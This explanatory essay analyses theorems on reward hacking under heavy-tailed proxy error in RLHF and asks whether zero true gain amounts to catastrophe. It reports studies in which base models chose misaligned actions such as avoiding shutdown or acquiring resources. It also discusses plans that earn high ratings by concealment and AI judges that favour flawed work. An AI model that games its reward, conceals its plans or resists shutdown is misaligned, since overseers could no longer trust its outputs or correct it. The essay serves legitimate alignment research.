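# Does zero true gain from optimizing a flawed proxy support claims of AI catastrophe?

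## What the theorems on heavy-tailed proxy error prove

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In machine learning, it applies whenever developers train a system against a score that only approximates what they want. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. Developers collect human judgements of a language model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to earn high predictions. Because the reward model is always somewhat wrong, developers add a penalty for departing from the original language model, hoping that the reward model's errors stay small near it.

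Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail. If the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning roughly that the chance of an error shrinks only slowly as errors get larger, then some policies stay as close as anyone likes to the starting model, earn a score as high as anyone likes, and are no more useful than the starting model was. They presented the result at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in December 2024, and writers on AI risk have cited it since. Training that leaves a system exactly as useful as it began has been wasted, but it is not obvious that wasted training is evidence for a catastrophe in the ordinary sense of the word, and the answer depends largely on what exactly the theorems state.

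### The setting

Let V be the *true utility* of an output, meaning how good it is by the standard that matters. Let U be the *proxy*, the score that training optimizes. The *error* X is the difference between them, so U = V + X. If a summary deserves a 3 and the reward model gives it a 7, then V is 3, U is 7 and X is 4.

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. The *base policy* is the policy before optimization, and its average true utility is the *starting level*, which the proofs set to zero for convenience. A statement such as "V goes to 0" therefore means that average true utility returns to the starting level, not that the system becomes worthless.

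*KL divergence* measures how far a policy P has moved from the base policy Q. It is the sum of P(y)·ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over all outputs y, measured in nats. If the base policy opens one reply in a thousand with a joke, a policy that does so in one reply in ten, and otherwise behaves the same, is about 0.37 nats away. One that never does so is only 0.001 nats away. Because P multiplies the logarithm, a policy can make a very rare behaviour many times more common with little KL divergence, provided that the behaviour remains rare, and the heavy-tail theorems rely on this.

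Training with a penalty means maximizing E[U] − β·KL, where E[U] is the average score and β sets the weight of the penalty. When this objective has an optimum, it is the base distribution with each output's probability multiplied by exp(U/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This operation is called *exponential tilting*. With two equally likely outputs that score 0 and 1, a β of 1 raises the probability of the better one to 73 per cent, and a β of 0.5 raises it to 88 per cent. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows that the tilt is the unique optimum when the set of possible outputs is finite. (Its β is the inverse of the one here.) Real training only approximates the tilt, but theorists often use it as a stand-in, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does for KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

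Developers can also fix a *divergence budget*, a cap on the KL, which then determines β. Kwa and colleagues point out that practitioners often do roughly this by adjusting β during training to hold the KL near a target. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write the problem in this form in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, and the optimum is again a tilt. With heavy tails, a fixed penalty and a fixed budget can give very different amounts of true utility, even though the optimum is a tilt in both cases.

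A tail is *heavy* if the probability of exceeding x, written F̄(x), falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(tx)·F̄(x) goes to infinity for every positive t. Otherwise it is *light*. Adult height has a light tail, with nobody ten times as tall as the average, while wealth has a heavy one. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and fewer than one in a hundred of the outcomes at least four standard deviations above its mean reach five. The standard heavy-tailed example is a Pareto distribution. With index 3, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x above 1, so doubling any threshold above 1 divides the chance by eight. The exponential distribution is the boundary case and counts as light-tailed.

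### High scores at almost no divergence

Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution of numbers with a finite mean. For any target M, however large, and any ε > 0, however small, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the original is below ε.

For any constant c and a distant threshold t, the proof constructs a new distribution from the original. It scales up the probability of everything beyond t until that region has total probability c/t, and scales down everything else to compensate. The region beyond t then contributes at least (c/t)·t = c to the mean. The new distribution's KL divergence from the original is at most about (c/t)·(−ln F̄(t)) nats, where F̄(t) is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, −ln F̄(t) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the divergence falls to zero as t increases, while the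 contribution to the mean remains at least c.

For the Pareto distribution with index 3, setting c = 100 and t = 1,000,000 puts one draw in ten thousand beyond a million. The mean rises by about 150, and the KL divergence is 0.003 nats. With t at a billion, the mean still rises by 150, but the KL divergence drops to about 0.000005 nats. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, raising the mean by 100 requires a KL divergence of at least 95 nats, whatever the threshold.

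Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The extension works because adding a given token to a text has only one possible result, and because the reward in RLHF depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues raise the probabilities of all texts that score above t by one factor and lower those of all other texts by another, then calculate the token-by-token probabilities that would generate this new distribution. The divergence is no larger than in Theorem 1. The resulting policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy nearly all the time, but very rarely produces a text with an extremely high score.

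True utility, V, first appears in Theorem 2. If V has a light tail under the base policy, a bounded divergence allows only a bounded gain in average V, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. If V is standard normal, a divergence of d nats can raise its average by at most √(2d). In that case, the policy above with a divergence of 0.003 nats could add at most 0.08 to average V, while it added 150 to the score.

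Corollary 1 proves that when V is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, the average score can go to infinity as KL goes to zero, while average utility "approaches a value no higher than the base policy". How far below it might go depends on the lower tail of V and the size of the budget. The corollary doesn't require V and X to be independent, which makes it the paper's most robust result. V ends at its starting level because the policy ends up almost identical to the base policy, though it is surprising that such a policy can earn so high a score.

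### Light tails, and selection by threshold

Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, in which X and V both have light tails and V has no upper limit. The average of V at the optimum of the penalized objective then grows without limit as β shrinks to zero. The formal statement omits the condition that X and V are independent, but the paper's heading and discussion both supply it. Under independence, the factor exp((V+X)/β) splits into exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), so the tilt acts on V as though X were absent. If V is standard normal, its average rises by exactly 1/β.

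An exponential tail counts as light, but it can still limit the gain. If the error has an exponential tail with mean 1, the tilted distribution exists only while 1/β is below 1, so a standard normal V can never gain more than 1. Unlimited gain requires tails that fall faster than every exponential, as the normal distribution's do.

Kwa and colleagues also study a cruder kind of optimization, which discards every output that scores below a threshold t. Their two theorems about it assume that X, the error, and V are independent. Theorem 5 also assumes that X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed, and that V's tail is lighter than X's by somewhat more than a linear factor. V may still be heavy-tailed. Under these assumptions, the average V of the remaining outputs returns to its starting level as t rises. Kwa and colleagues take this to show that the problem is not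 specific to KL divergence. Theorem 6 instead assumes that X's tail falls faster than any exponential, in a reasonably smooth way, and concludes that the average V of the remaining outputs grows without limit as t rises.

When the error is heavy-tailed, clearing a very high threshold gives almost no information about V. To clear a threshold of 10, an output with V = 1 needs an error above 9, and an output with V = 0 needs an error above 10. With standard normal errors, the output with V = 1 is nearly 15,000 times as likely to clear the threshold. With Pareto errors of index 3, it is 1.37 times as likely, and at a threshold of 1,000 the ratio falls to 1.003. The full proof, which also appears in the 2023 post *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, divides the possible values of V into four ranges. In the middle range, the error's tail is so flat that selection barely changes V's distribution,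 and the other three ranges contribute too little to matter. The post also briefly proves that this kind of selection never lowers the average V when the error is independent of V.

Light tails without independence are not enough for unlimited gain. In a footnote Kwa and colleagues give an error that is zero on average for every value of V but is nonzero only when V lies between −1 and 1. Hard selection then favours outputs in that interval, since only there can an error lift the score, and V cannot grow. (The footnote puts the limit of average V at 0. It looks as if it should be 1, since a normal error favours the top of the interval, but either way the gain stops.)

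### Which policy would training find?

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that bad policies exist, but they do not identify the policy that training would reach. With an uncapped heavy tail, the penalized objective has no maximum, so for any policy there is another that does better. Tilting requires dividing by the average of exp(U/β) under the base policy, and a heavy upper tail makes that average infinite for every β, so the tilted distribution does not exist. The objective keeps increasing along the family of policies in Corollary 1, but it also keeps increasing along other families, including some that move far from the base policy and gain true utility on the way.

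Kwa and colleagues write that the outcome under a plain penalty depends on training dynamics. They think it more likely that score and divergence both go to infinity than that divergence vanishes, which would leave room for V to rise as well. They do expect little or no gain in some other situations, such as when the objective combines a KL penalty with a bounded function of the average score, like a sigmoid. Once the score term is close to its ceiling, the objective can improve only by shrinking the divergence, and V shrinks back with it.

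The other situation, probably the more realistic one, is a cap on divergence. They analyze it with a toy model in which training can adjust the true quality of responses, the frequency of reward hacking (outputs with an extremely large X) and the severity of each hack. With a heavy tail, more severe hacks add a lot of score for little extra divergence. To stay under the cap, training must offset that extra divergence by moving either the frequency of hacking or the quality of responses back toward the base policy. When the score already comes mostly from hacks, reducing their frequency loses a large share of it, whereas reducing quality loses only a few points. They conclude that E[V] is likely to end near its starting level, but present this as a judgement without a proof.

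They also suggest that very large scores could push V below its starting value if X and V compete for limited resources, but that argument rests on other work, and none of the six theorems supports it.

They note that a bounded or light-tailed reward removes the problem, and the open reward models they tested appear to be light-tailed. Zhang and colleagues instead replace the KL penalty with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. They prove that, for any fixed limit on this divergence, the proxy score can rise only by a limited amount. Their proof covers a family of distributions that includes some with heavy tails, though none as heavy as the Pareto. The proof limits the proxy score but does not by itself show that V increases.

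### A worked example with a capped tail

Real systems do have a best policy, because a language model with a limited context length has finitely many possible outputs and so a highest possible score. Strictly speaking, its reward therefore cannot have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues call such a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it follows a heavy-tailed curve up to large enough values. A capped Pareto distribution is a simple model of this.

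Let V be standard normal, and let X be an independent Pareto variable of index 3, with any draw above 1,000 set to 1,000. Under the base policy, X averages 1.5 and equals 1,000 for one output in a billion.

With a fixed penalty, the tilt splits into a factor for V and a factor for X, so the average of V rises by 1/β whatever the distribution of the error. With β = 1, it rises by 1. The error raises the divergence to 21.2 nats, because at this β practically every output is one of the one-in-a-billion outputs that reach the cap. True utility still improves because, by assumption, a hack is as likely as any other output to be good.

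Now fix the budget at 5 nats and let β adjust. A tilt strength 1/β of about 0.0196 uses up the whole budget. Roughly 23 per cent of outputs then sit at the cap, a few per cent more have large errors below it, and the remainder look like ordinary outputs of the base policy. The average score is up by about 271. V is up by 0.02. (If one discards draws above 1,000 instead of recording them as 1,000, the tilt strength is 0.0215 and the score gains about 247, so the picture hardly changes.)

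The same calculation for other errors gives the following, with V standard normal throughout.

| Error X | KL at β = 1 | Gain in V at β = 1 | Gain in U at 5 nats | Gain in V at 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Standard normal | 1.0 | 1 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| Pareto, capped at 1,000 | 21.2 | 1 | 271 | 0.02 |
| Pareto, capped at 1,000,000 | 41.9 | 1 | about 130,000 | 0.00004 |

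The last two rows illustrate the toy model of quality, frequency and severity. At the 5-nat optimum with a cap of 1,000, one more nat of divergence adds about 51 points of score, nearly all of it through hacks. The first nat used on V alone would add 1.4 points. Almost the entire budget therefore goes into error at the optimum, and a higher cap increases the imbalance.

The 5-nat optimum in the example produces hacks in about a quarter of its outputs, so anyone who read a handful of samples would notice. The policies of Theorem 1 are nearly invisible, which is possible only because the error there has no upper limit. The cap also limits how much divergence can be used to increase the error. Moving all the probability to the cap of 1,000 takes about 20.7 nats, and any further budget increases V. At 25.7 nats the gain in V is back to about 3.16, the same as 5 nats would give with no error at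 all. Without a cap, the error can always use more divergence, so no budget is large enough for this recovery.

### Three comparisons

Whether 0.02 is a bad result depends on the reference point, and the literature on Goodhart's law uses at least three.

The most demanding yardstick is the best reachable outcome. With a perfect proxy, 5 nats would have raised V by 3.16, so the heavy-tailed error has eliminated almost all of the possible gain. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses this kind of yardstick to define the "weak" form of the law, in which the expected value of the goal stays below some level short of its maximum however hard one optimizes. The paper places a light-tailed goal with an independent heavy-tailed error in this category. A system can fall short in this way and still be somewhat better than before.

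The final V can also be compared with its peak under lighter optimization. Selection by threshold often raises V at first and later loses the gain. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the 2023 post in which the phrase "catastrophic Goodhart" appears, describes this pattern and explains that harder selection selects more and more for error. In a synthetic version, Kwa and colleagues drew X and V independently, gave V twice the standard deviation of X in most runs, and kept the highest-scoring of N samples, for N from 1 to 65,536. With normal errors, V rose throughout. With lognormal or Student-t errors (both heavy-tailed), V peaked and then declined, with the decline starting around N = 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases and around 100,000 in the sixth. With errors from the Lévy distribution, so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, V never rose noticeably above its starting value. A decline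 from the peak is a loss to a developer who could have stopped earlier, but the final system may still be no worse than the one that went into training. The capped Pareto example has no such peak under exponential tilting, because V rises by 1/β, which only grows with the budget.

*Zero true gain* means that average true utility after optimization equals the starting level. *Positive harm* means that it is below that level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimizing the metric is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi's version of "strong" is more extreme, since it requires the true goal to head for its minimum. Outside this literature, a *catastrophe* is positive harm that is very large and hard to reverse. The result in both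 Corollary 1 and Theorem 5 is zero true gain. The 2023 post uses the language of catastrophe because, in terms of V, the result is "as bad as if we hadn't conditioned at all".

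## The case that the theorems show wasted effort, not harm

A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* quoted that last line in a comment and objected to the word "catastrophic". The reader would use it only for outcomes much worse than average, such as an AI using people's atoms for something else. "Being as bad as if you hadn't optimized at all isn't very bad", the reader wrote, because everyone started there. A company like OpenAI might even conclude from the post that its training does no harm in the worst case, and continue at full speed.

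The authors answered that they had considered this connotation and had not found a better name. They had in mind *catastrophic forgetting*, a machine-learning term for a model losing its skill at one task when developers train it on another. Such a model has no skill left at the old task, but it doesn't perform far worse than chance. The analogy suits selection by threshold, where V often rises and then loses the whole gain. It suits Corollary 1 less well, because policies that stay next to the base policy never had a gain to lose.

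They also explained why they had not looked for catastrophic outcomes. They were studying what Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call regressional Goodhart. In its simplest version, the measure is the goal plus normally distributed noise. A very high measure then usually reflects both real quality and luck, so selecting for it raises the goal, though by less than the measure. Extremal Goodhart is a different problem, in which extreme values of the measure occur only in situations unlike the ordinary ones where the measure tracked the goal.

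The authors replied that earlier papers had already formalized how optimizing one goal can damage another, and that they found it more interesting that results could be bad even when the error is independent of true utility. In that case, they said, utility cannot fall below its starting level. A worse outcome would require an assumption about how the error depends on utility, and they hadn't found a simple one. They still thought extremal Goodhart was the more important problem overall, and they added that for a superintelligent system the starting level might itself be a disaster.

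### Why independent error cannot lower true utility

The reader's case rests on the claim about independence, which has a short proof. Suppose a developer keeps only the outputs with V + X ≥ t. An output with true utility v passes if its error is at least t − v. Call the chance of this s(v). If X is independent of V, every output draws its error from the same distribution, so s(v) never falls as v rises, because a better output needs less luck. Selection multiplies the probability of each value v by s(v) and then rescales, so the average of V changes by

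E[V | pass] − E[V] = Cov(V, s(V)) / E[s(V)].

The covariance between an output's true utility V and its chance of passing s(V) can't be negative. If two outputs are drawn independently, with utilities V and V′, twice the covariance is the average of (V − V′)·(s(V) − s(V′)). This product is never negative, because the output with higher utility has at least as good a chance of passing. Average true utility after selection is therefore at least the starting level, for any threshold and any error distribution.

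Suppose V is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the error is Pareto with index 3. At a threshold of 10, one in 729 outputs with V = 1 passes and one in 1,331 with V = −1, so V averages 0.29 among those that pass. At a threshold of 1,000 it averages 0.003. As the threshold rises further, the average approaches zero but never becomes negative.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves the same thing by holding the error fixed instead. If X equals x, passing means V is at least t − x, and throwing away the lowest values of V cannot reduce its average. This is true for every x, so it remains true after averaging over x. The proof needs independence because otherwise fixing X could change the distribution of V.

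When V is independent of the error X, exponential tilting, as in Theorem 4, changes the distribution of V as though X were absent. If λ = 1/β is the strength of the tilt, the average of V is m(λ) = E[V·e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)], and its derivative is the variance of V under the tilted distribution. A variance can't be negative, so m(λ) starts at V's untilted average when λ = 0 and never decreases. Unlike selection by threshold, tilting with independent error can't make the average of V rise and then fall.

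The tilting proof doesn't cover an uncapped heavy tail, because the tilt does not exist there. But the covariance argument extends to any method that multiplies each output's probability by a weight w(U) that never decreases with the score. Outputs with true utility v then receive an average weight of E[w(v + X)], which never decreases with v, so the comparison of two draws works as before. The argument therefore covers keeping the best of N samples and the policies that Kwa and colleagues construct in Theorems 1 and 3.

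The same argument applies to the probability that V exceeds any level a. A variable that equals 1 when V is above a, and 0 otherwise, never decreases as V increases, so it can replace V in the argument. Its average is the probability that V exceeds a, so that probability cannot fall. Under independent error, then, optimizing the score cannot lower the average of V or make outputs below any given level of quality more common.

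The argument does not need full independence. It is enough that a better output is always at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score. The error can be biased, or larger for some outputs than for others, as long as this condition holds. The strongest version of the reader's position is probably that, under this condition, optimizing the score may be useless but does no harm.

Even when error and V are independent, a policy could score highly and still be harmful, by producing outputs with enormous errors and favouring those with low V among them. But the objective doesn't reward it for favouring them. In the proof of Theorem 3, Kwa and colleagues split the KL divergence into the divergence between the two distributions of scores and the average divergence among outputs with the same score. Favouring one output over another with an equal score increases the second term without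 raising the score. An exact optimizer therefore reweights outputs by score alone, although real training could drift away from this.

### What "harmful" means in El-Mhamdi and Hoang

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the same model, in which the measure M is the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. They find that long-tailed discrepancies can cause their strong, "harmful" form of Goodhart's law, which seems to contradict the results above. But when ξ is independent of G, as it is in all but one of their theorems, the proofs above show that selecting for M cannot take the average of G below its starting level, so "harmful" must mean something else there.

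Their definitions of weak and strong Goodhart's law don't involve the average of the goal G before selection. Both use the correlation between G and the measure M among the top fraction α of candidates by M. Goodhart's law is weak if that correlation is close to zero and strong if it is negative. A negative correlation means that among candidates already selected, a higher measure tends to go with a lower goal, so selecting harder lowers the average goal from its current level. This is harm relative to gentler selection, but the average can fall a long way from its peak without dropping below its starting level.

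In the paper's main example, G is uniform between 0 and 1, so its average starts at 0.5, and the error has a power-law density proportional to x^(−β). When the error is small and β is 3.5, the average of G climbs almost to 1 as selection tightens, then drops sharply. The paper's formula gives an average of 0.88 at a threshold of 1.1, 0.64 at 2, 0.52 at 10 and 0.502 at 100. For a large threshold m, the average is approximately 1/2 + (β − 1)/(12m), which is always above 0.5.

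At a threshold of 10, a candidate whose goal is 1 is 1.3 times as likely to pass as one whose goal is 0, which keeps the average goal of the passing group above 0.5. But the worse candidate needs a larger error to pass, and a power-law error tends to overshoot the minimum needed in proportion to that minimum. If both pass, the better candidate has an expected score of 16.0 and the worse one 16.7, so goal and score are negatively correlated within the group. With tails near β = 4 and very small errors, the correlation can reach −1/2, and it fades back to zero as the threshold rises further.

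Their practical advice also fits the view that the theorems show wasted effort, not harm, since it concerns when to stop. They suggest that if the goal and the measure have a correlation of 0.99, it can be counter-productive to keep fewer than the top 14 per cent. They also find cases in which selection becomes counter-productive only when it is far stricter.

| Goal G | Error ξ | Average goal as selection tightens |
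|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Exponential | Rises to a plateau and stays there |
| Normal | Normal | Rises without limit |
| Uniform | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the starting level |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail than the goal | Rises without limit |
| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail than the goal | Rises, then falls back to the starting level |
| Uniform | Log-normal | Rises, dips and rises again in numerical runs |

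The exponential plateau is at 0.90 if the error averages 0.1 and at 0.58 if it averages 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang have no proof for the log-normal case and warn that their numerical results may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, it can't last. A log-normal error is subexponential and a uniform goal is bounded, so by Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues the average must eventually return to 0.5.

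The word "much" in the fifth row matters because a slightly heavier tail in the error is not enough to make even the gain disappear. According to the formal theorem, the correlation is negative whenever the error has the heavier power law, but the constant in the proof has the right sign only if the two exponents differ by more than 1. For a smaller difference, the formulas in the proof give a positive correlation and an average goal that grows without limit. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues likewise requires V's tail to be lighter by somewhat more than a linear factor.

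El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommender system. In each of 100 rounds it shows a user some content, represented by a number, and the user asks for a higher or lower one. The user's taste drifts toward what they have already seen, and the measure underestimates this drift. Out of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the best scored 56,539 on the true goal, and the one that scored highest on the measure got 986 on the true goal. That is a large missed gain, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't report the average over all candidates, so it is unclear whether the chosen algorithm was worse than a random pick. The proofs above can't settle this, because the error in this simulation depends on the algorithm in much the same way as the goal does.

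Only the worst-case theorem proves that the average goal falls below its starting level, and in that case it falls without limit. That theorem no longer assumes that the error is independent of the goal, and it gives the error its thickest tail where the goal is lowest.

### Where the argument stops

The company in the reader's example would still be wrong to conclude from the theorems that no harm will occur. Corollary 1 gives only an upper bound on average utility. The lower bound comes from independence, which the corollary doesn't assume.

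A small divergence budget by itself limits how far average utility V can fall, provided that V's lower tail is light. If V is standard normal, the most a policy can lose in average V equals the most it can gain, which is very little for the policies of Theorem 1 because their divergence is close to zero. With a budget of 5 nats, however, the possible loss is 3.16, or more than three standard deviations, so whether optimization only wastes effort depends on the relationship between error and utility.

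Kwa and colleagues write that independence seems to be violated in practice, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call it a simplifying assumption and set out to do without it. In the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an author offered a limited justification. Some features of an AI's plan, such as a solution to a real problem, raise a human's rating because they make the plan better. Others, such as sophisticated words or an optimistic tone, raise the rating without improving the plan, and as a toy model one can treat the two kinds as separate and unrelated. That seems fair for an optimistic tone but less plausible for a plan that earns its rating by concealing what it would do, since concealment raises the rating more when the plan is worse.

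The post itself gives a reason for doubt that doesn't require deception. More complicated or heavily optimized plans probably have larger effects on the world and are harder to evaluate, so V and X would both vary more among them. An ambitious and very harmful plan could then be more likely to get an extreme rating than a modest, harmless one. That would break the ordering that protects true utility, in which better outputs are always at least as likely to reach a high score.

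The argument also leaves out the cost of optimizing. The reader conceded that heavy optimization with no return wastes resources, and that V presumably doesn't include them. If V included what developers spend on computing, human ratings and staff time, zero true gain would count as a loss equal to the cost of the training run. Strictly speaking, that is harm, but it is limited to what the developer chose to spend, and the developer can stop once someone measures V and finds that it hasn't changed.

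## The case that returning to the starting level can be a catastrophe

In a second reply to the reader, one of the authors suggested that the reader was picturing the starting level as a random policy, an agent too incompetent to do much damage, so that everyone goes about their lives as before. But developers first pretrain a capable model on a huge amount of text and then try to align it. If the alignment step adds nothing, the model is no more aligned than it was after pretraining, which the author called a bad outcome for OpenAI. For a superintelligent system, which might be able to bring about almost anything, the author thought the starting level might be better understood as putting the world irreversibly in a random state, which would be a global catastrophe. This is presumably because people could live in very few of the possible states of the world.

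### What zero gain is measured against

The reader and the author agree about the theorems and disagree about the baseline. The benefit of deploying the optimized system, compared with deploying nothing, is a sum of two differences:

(average V after optimization − average V of the base policy) + (average V of the base policy − value of deploying nothing).

Zero true gain means that the first difference is zero. The theorems do not limit the second difference, which is easy to overlook because the proofs set the starting level to zero for convenience.

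Suppose 99 of every 100 actions a base policy takes are useful and one does damage. The table gives the average value of an action, compared with deploying nothing, under three assumptions about what the actions can achieve.

| Setting | Worth of a useful action | Cost of a damaging action | Average per action | Change due to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present role | 1 | 10 | 0.89 | 0 |
| More power, benefit and damage grow alike | 100 | 1,000 | 89 | 0 |
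| More power, damage grows faster | 100 | 100,000 | −901 | 0 |

If the developer shelves the system, zero gain means it has only wasted the training. If the developer releases it in its present role, users get a mildly useful system that training was supposed to improve. Only the last row resembles what the author had in mind, and it requires more than power, because damage also has to grow faster than benefit. Irreversible damage would meet that condition, since it also ends any later benefits.

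Formal work on reward hacking mostly leaves out this second difference. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) says reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has lower true reward than the base policy, so zero true gain doesn't count. It uses this baseline because a designer whose optimized policy does worse may be better off using the base policy. That presumes the base policy is acceptable to use, which the reply's author doubts. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses no baseline. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and proves that over the set of all stochastic policies this is possible only if one of the two reward functions is constant. By this standard, a fall in V from a peak is evidence of a hackable proxy even if V stays above its starting level, while a V that never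 moves is not. Neither definition distinguishes the rows of the table.

### The premise about the prior

In the author's scenario, the catastrophe comes from deploying an unaligned prior. The theorems only explain why training might have failed to fix it. The same disaster would happen if the developer skipped the training and released the base policy, or if the training failed because of a software bug.

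The argument assumes that the base policy, with the power it would have in use, produces outcomes that are on average far worse than those of not using it, and hard to reverse. It also assumes that somebody deploys the system. That might not happen, because V covers everything that matters about an output, including whether it is useful. If all of V is back at its starting level, the developer has a chatbot that is no more helpful than the raw pretrained model, and would probably notice. A system that has become useful while its alignment has stayed the same is more worrying. To get that case from the theorems, one has to let V stand for alignment alone and suppose that the usefulness comes from somewhere else.

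The scenario also depends on what "random state" means. A system that acted at random would seldom change the world much, because large and lasting changes usually take many coordinated steps. The scenario requires a prior that is competent at carrying out plans but more or less arbitrary in which plans it picks. A language model's base policy is not arbitrary in this way, because it imitates text that people wrote, including text about AI.

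Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured something close to the premise. They define the *alignment prior* as the mix of good and bad behaviour to expect when a base model plays a given role, such as an AI assistant. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (small by current standards), varying only the training material about AI systems, and gave them 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. The misaligned action was always tempting, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. On the main set of questions, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time.

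Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary model's rate alone might reflect no inclination either way. The changes are more informative. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31 per cent, and adding synthetic documents in which AIs behave well, about 1 per cent of the training text, lowered it to 9 per cent. On questions for which the researchers had written no such documents, the rate was 40 per cent for the ordinary model, 22 per cent with filtering and 6 per cent with the added documents. After identical fine-tuning, and with a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with the added documents.

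Both sides can use this. Untreated priors do choose badly in a large share of high-stakes scenarios, and later training doesn't fully remove the tendency. But the prior is also something developers can change quite cheaply, which makes it a poor match for a random state of the world. Neither conclusion goes very far, because a choice between two written options shows what the model expects an AI assistant to do and says little about what it would do with real tools and a long task. Better evidence would come from giving such tools to base models of increasing capability and comparing the results with doing nothing. If serious damage grew faster than useful work, the premise would gain support. If the rate of damage fell as capability rose, it would lose some. (Some proposed safeguards simply assume that the prior is safe.)

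### Ordinary waste

If the premise is false, the remaining loss comes from the wasted training, and the largest part of it may well be the better methods that nobody tried. Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents only during the final tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit, and each of their full training runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours. A developer who spent a year adjusting a KL penalty against a heavy-tailed reward model, and never tried anything similar, would have lost a good deal.

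Later work can make up such losses, however, so they are not a catastrophe. A deadline could change this. If a dangerous system will be deployed next year whatever happens, a wasted year may mean that nobody has a working method by then. But the damage would then come from the dangerous system, so the argument again depends on the premise about the prior.

### When a high score persuades people

Optimization that produces no true gain is more dangerous when people mistake it for success. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of a developer who wants an unaligned AI to write alignment research. It models this as drawing a document at random from all strings of 10,000 bits, roughly 200 words of text, and keeping it only if a human rates it highly. V is the true quality of the plan and X is the rater's error. The scheme works if judging proposals is substantially easier than writing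 them, which the paper describes as a crux of the alignment researcher John Wentworth's disagreement with his fellow researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Leike.

When the rater's errors are independent of plan quality and selection is very strong, the chosen plan beats a random one only if the errors are not heavy-tailed or, where quality is heavy-tailed, not much heavier-tailed than quality. Nobody knows which case applies to alignment plans, so the authors advise looking for a judge that has light-tailed errors, can evaluate plans in an extremely complicated domain, and is not itself dangerous. They add that dependence between error and quality may sometimes help, since a formal proof can be both an excellent plan and an easy one to check.

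A random string of 10,000 bits is gibberish, and a selected plan that is no better than gibberish does no harm if nobody uses it. But a misleading score can lead people to switch on a powerful system that they would otherwise have held back. That moves them from the baseline where nobody deploys anything to the one where a powerful, unaligned prior is at work. This is probably the best way to connect the theorems to a catastrophe.

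Suppose that one proposal in a hundred is sound, with V = 1, that the rest are useless, with V = 0, and that a proposal gets a rating above 10. If the rater's errors are standard normal, the chance that the proposal is sound is 99.3 per cent. If they follow a Pareto distribution with index 3, the chance is 1.4 per cent, and for a rating above 1,000 it is 1.0 per cent, the same as before the rating. A reviewer who wrongly assumed normal errors would be almost certain that the proposal was sound when it was very probably useless.

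The reviewer has to be rather careless to trust a rating above 10, though. With normal errors, even a sound proposal would get one only about once in 10^19 attempts, so the rating should itself raise suspicion. If the scale stops at 10, a top mark looks ordinary, but then the error can't be heavy-tailed. In practice, false assurance may come more from judges who are wrong in predictable ways than from heavy tails.

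*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automating alignment research could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), even if no AI is trying to sabotage anything. Researchers could then believe that an egregiously misaligned AI is safe. Optimizing research for human approval concentrates the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. AI agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones, and agents that share weights and training data may make the same mistakes. In most fields, repeated attempts expose such errors, but an irreversible deployment allows only one attempt.

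There is some evidence that judges of research, at least AI ones, are unreliable in this way. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 1,858 experiment proposals reconstructed from published papers with a copy containing a deliberate methodological flaw. Claude Opus 5 picked out the sounder version 77.9 per cent of the time, and models tended to favour flawed designs that looked more specific or conventional. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), AI reviewers scored the AI-written plan above the human-written one in all eight projects, whereas a human panel preferred the human plan in five. Eight projects is a small sample, but an error that depends on who wrote the plan is far from independent noise.

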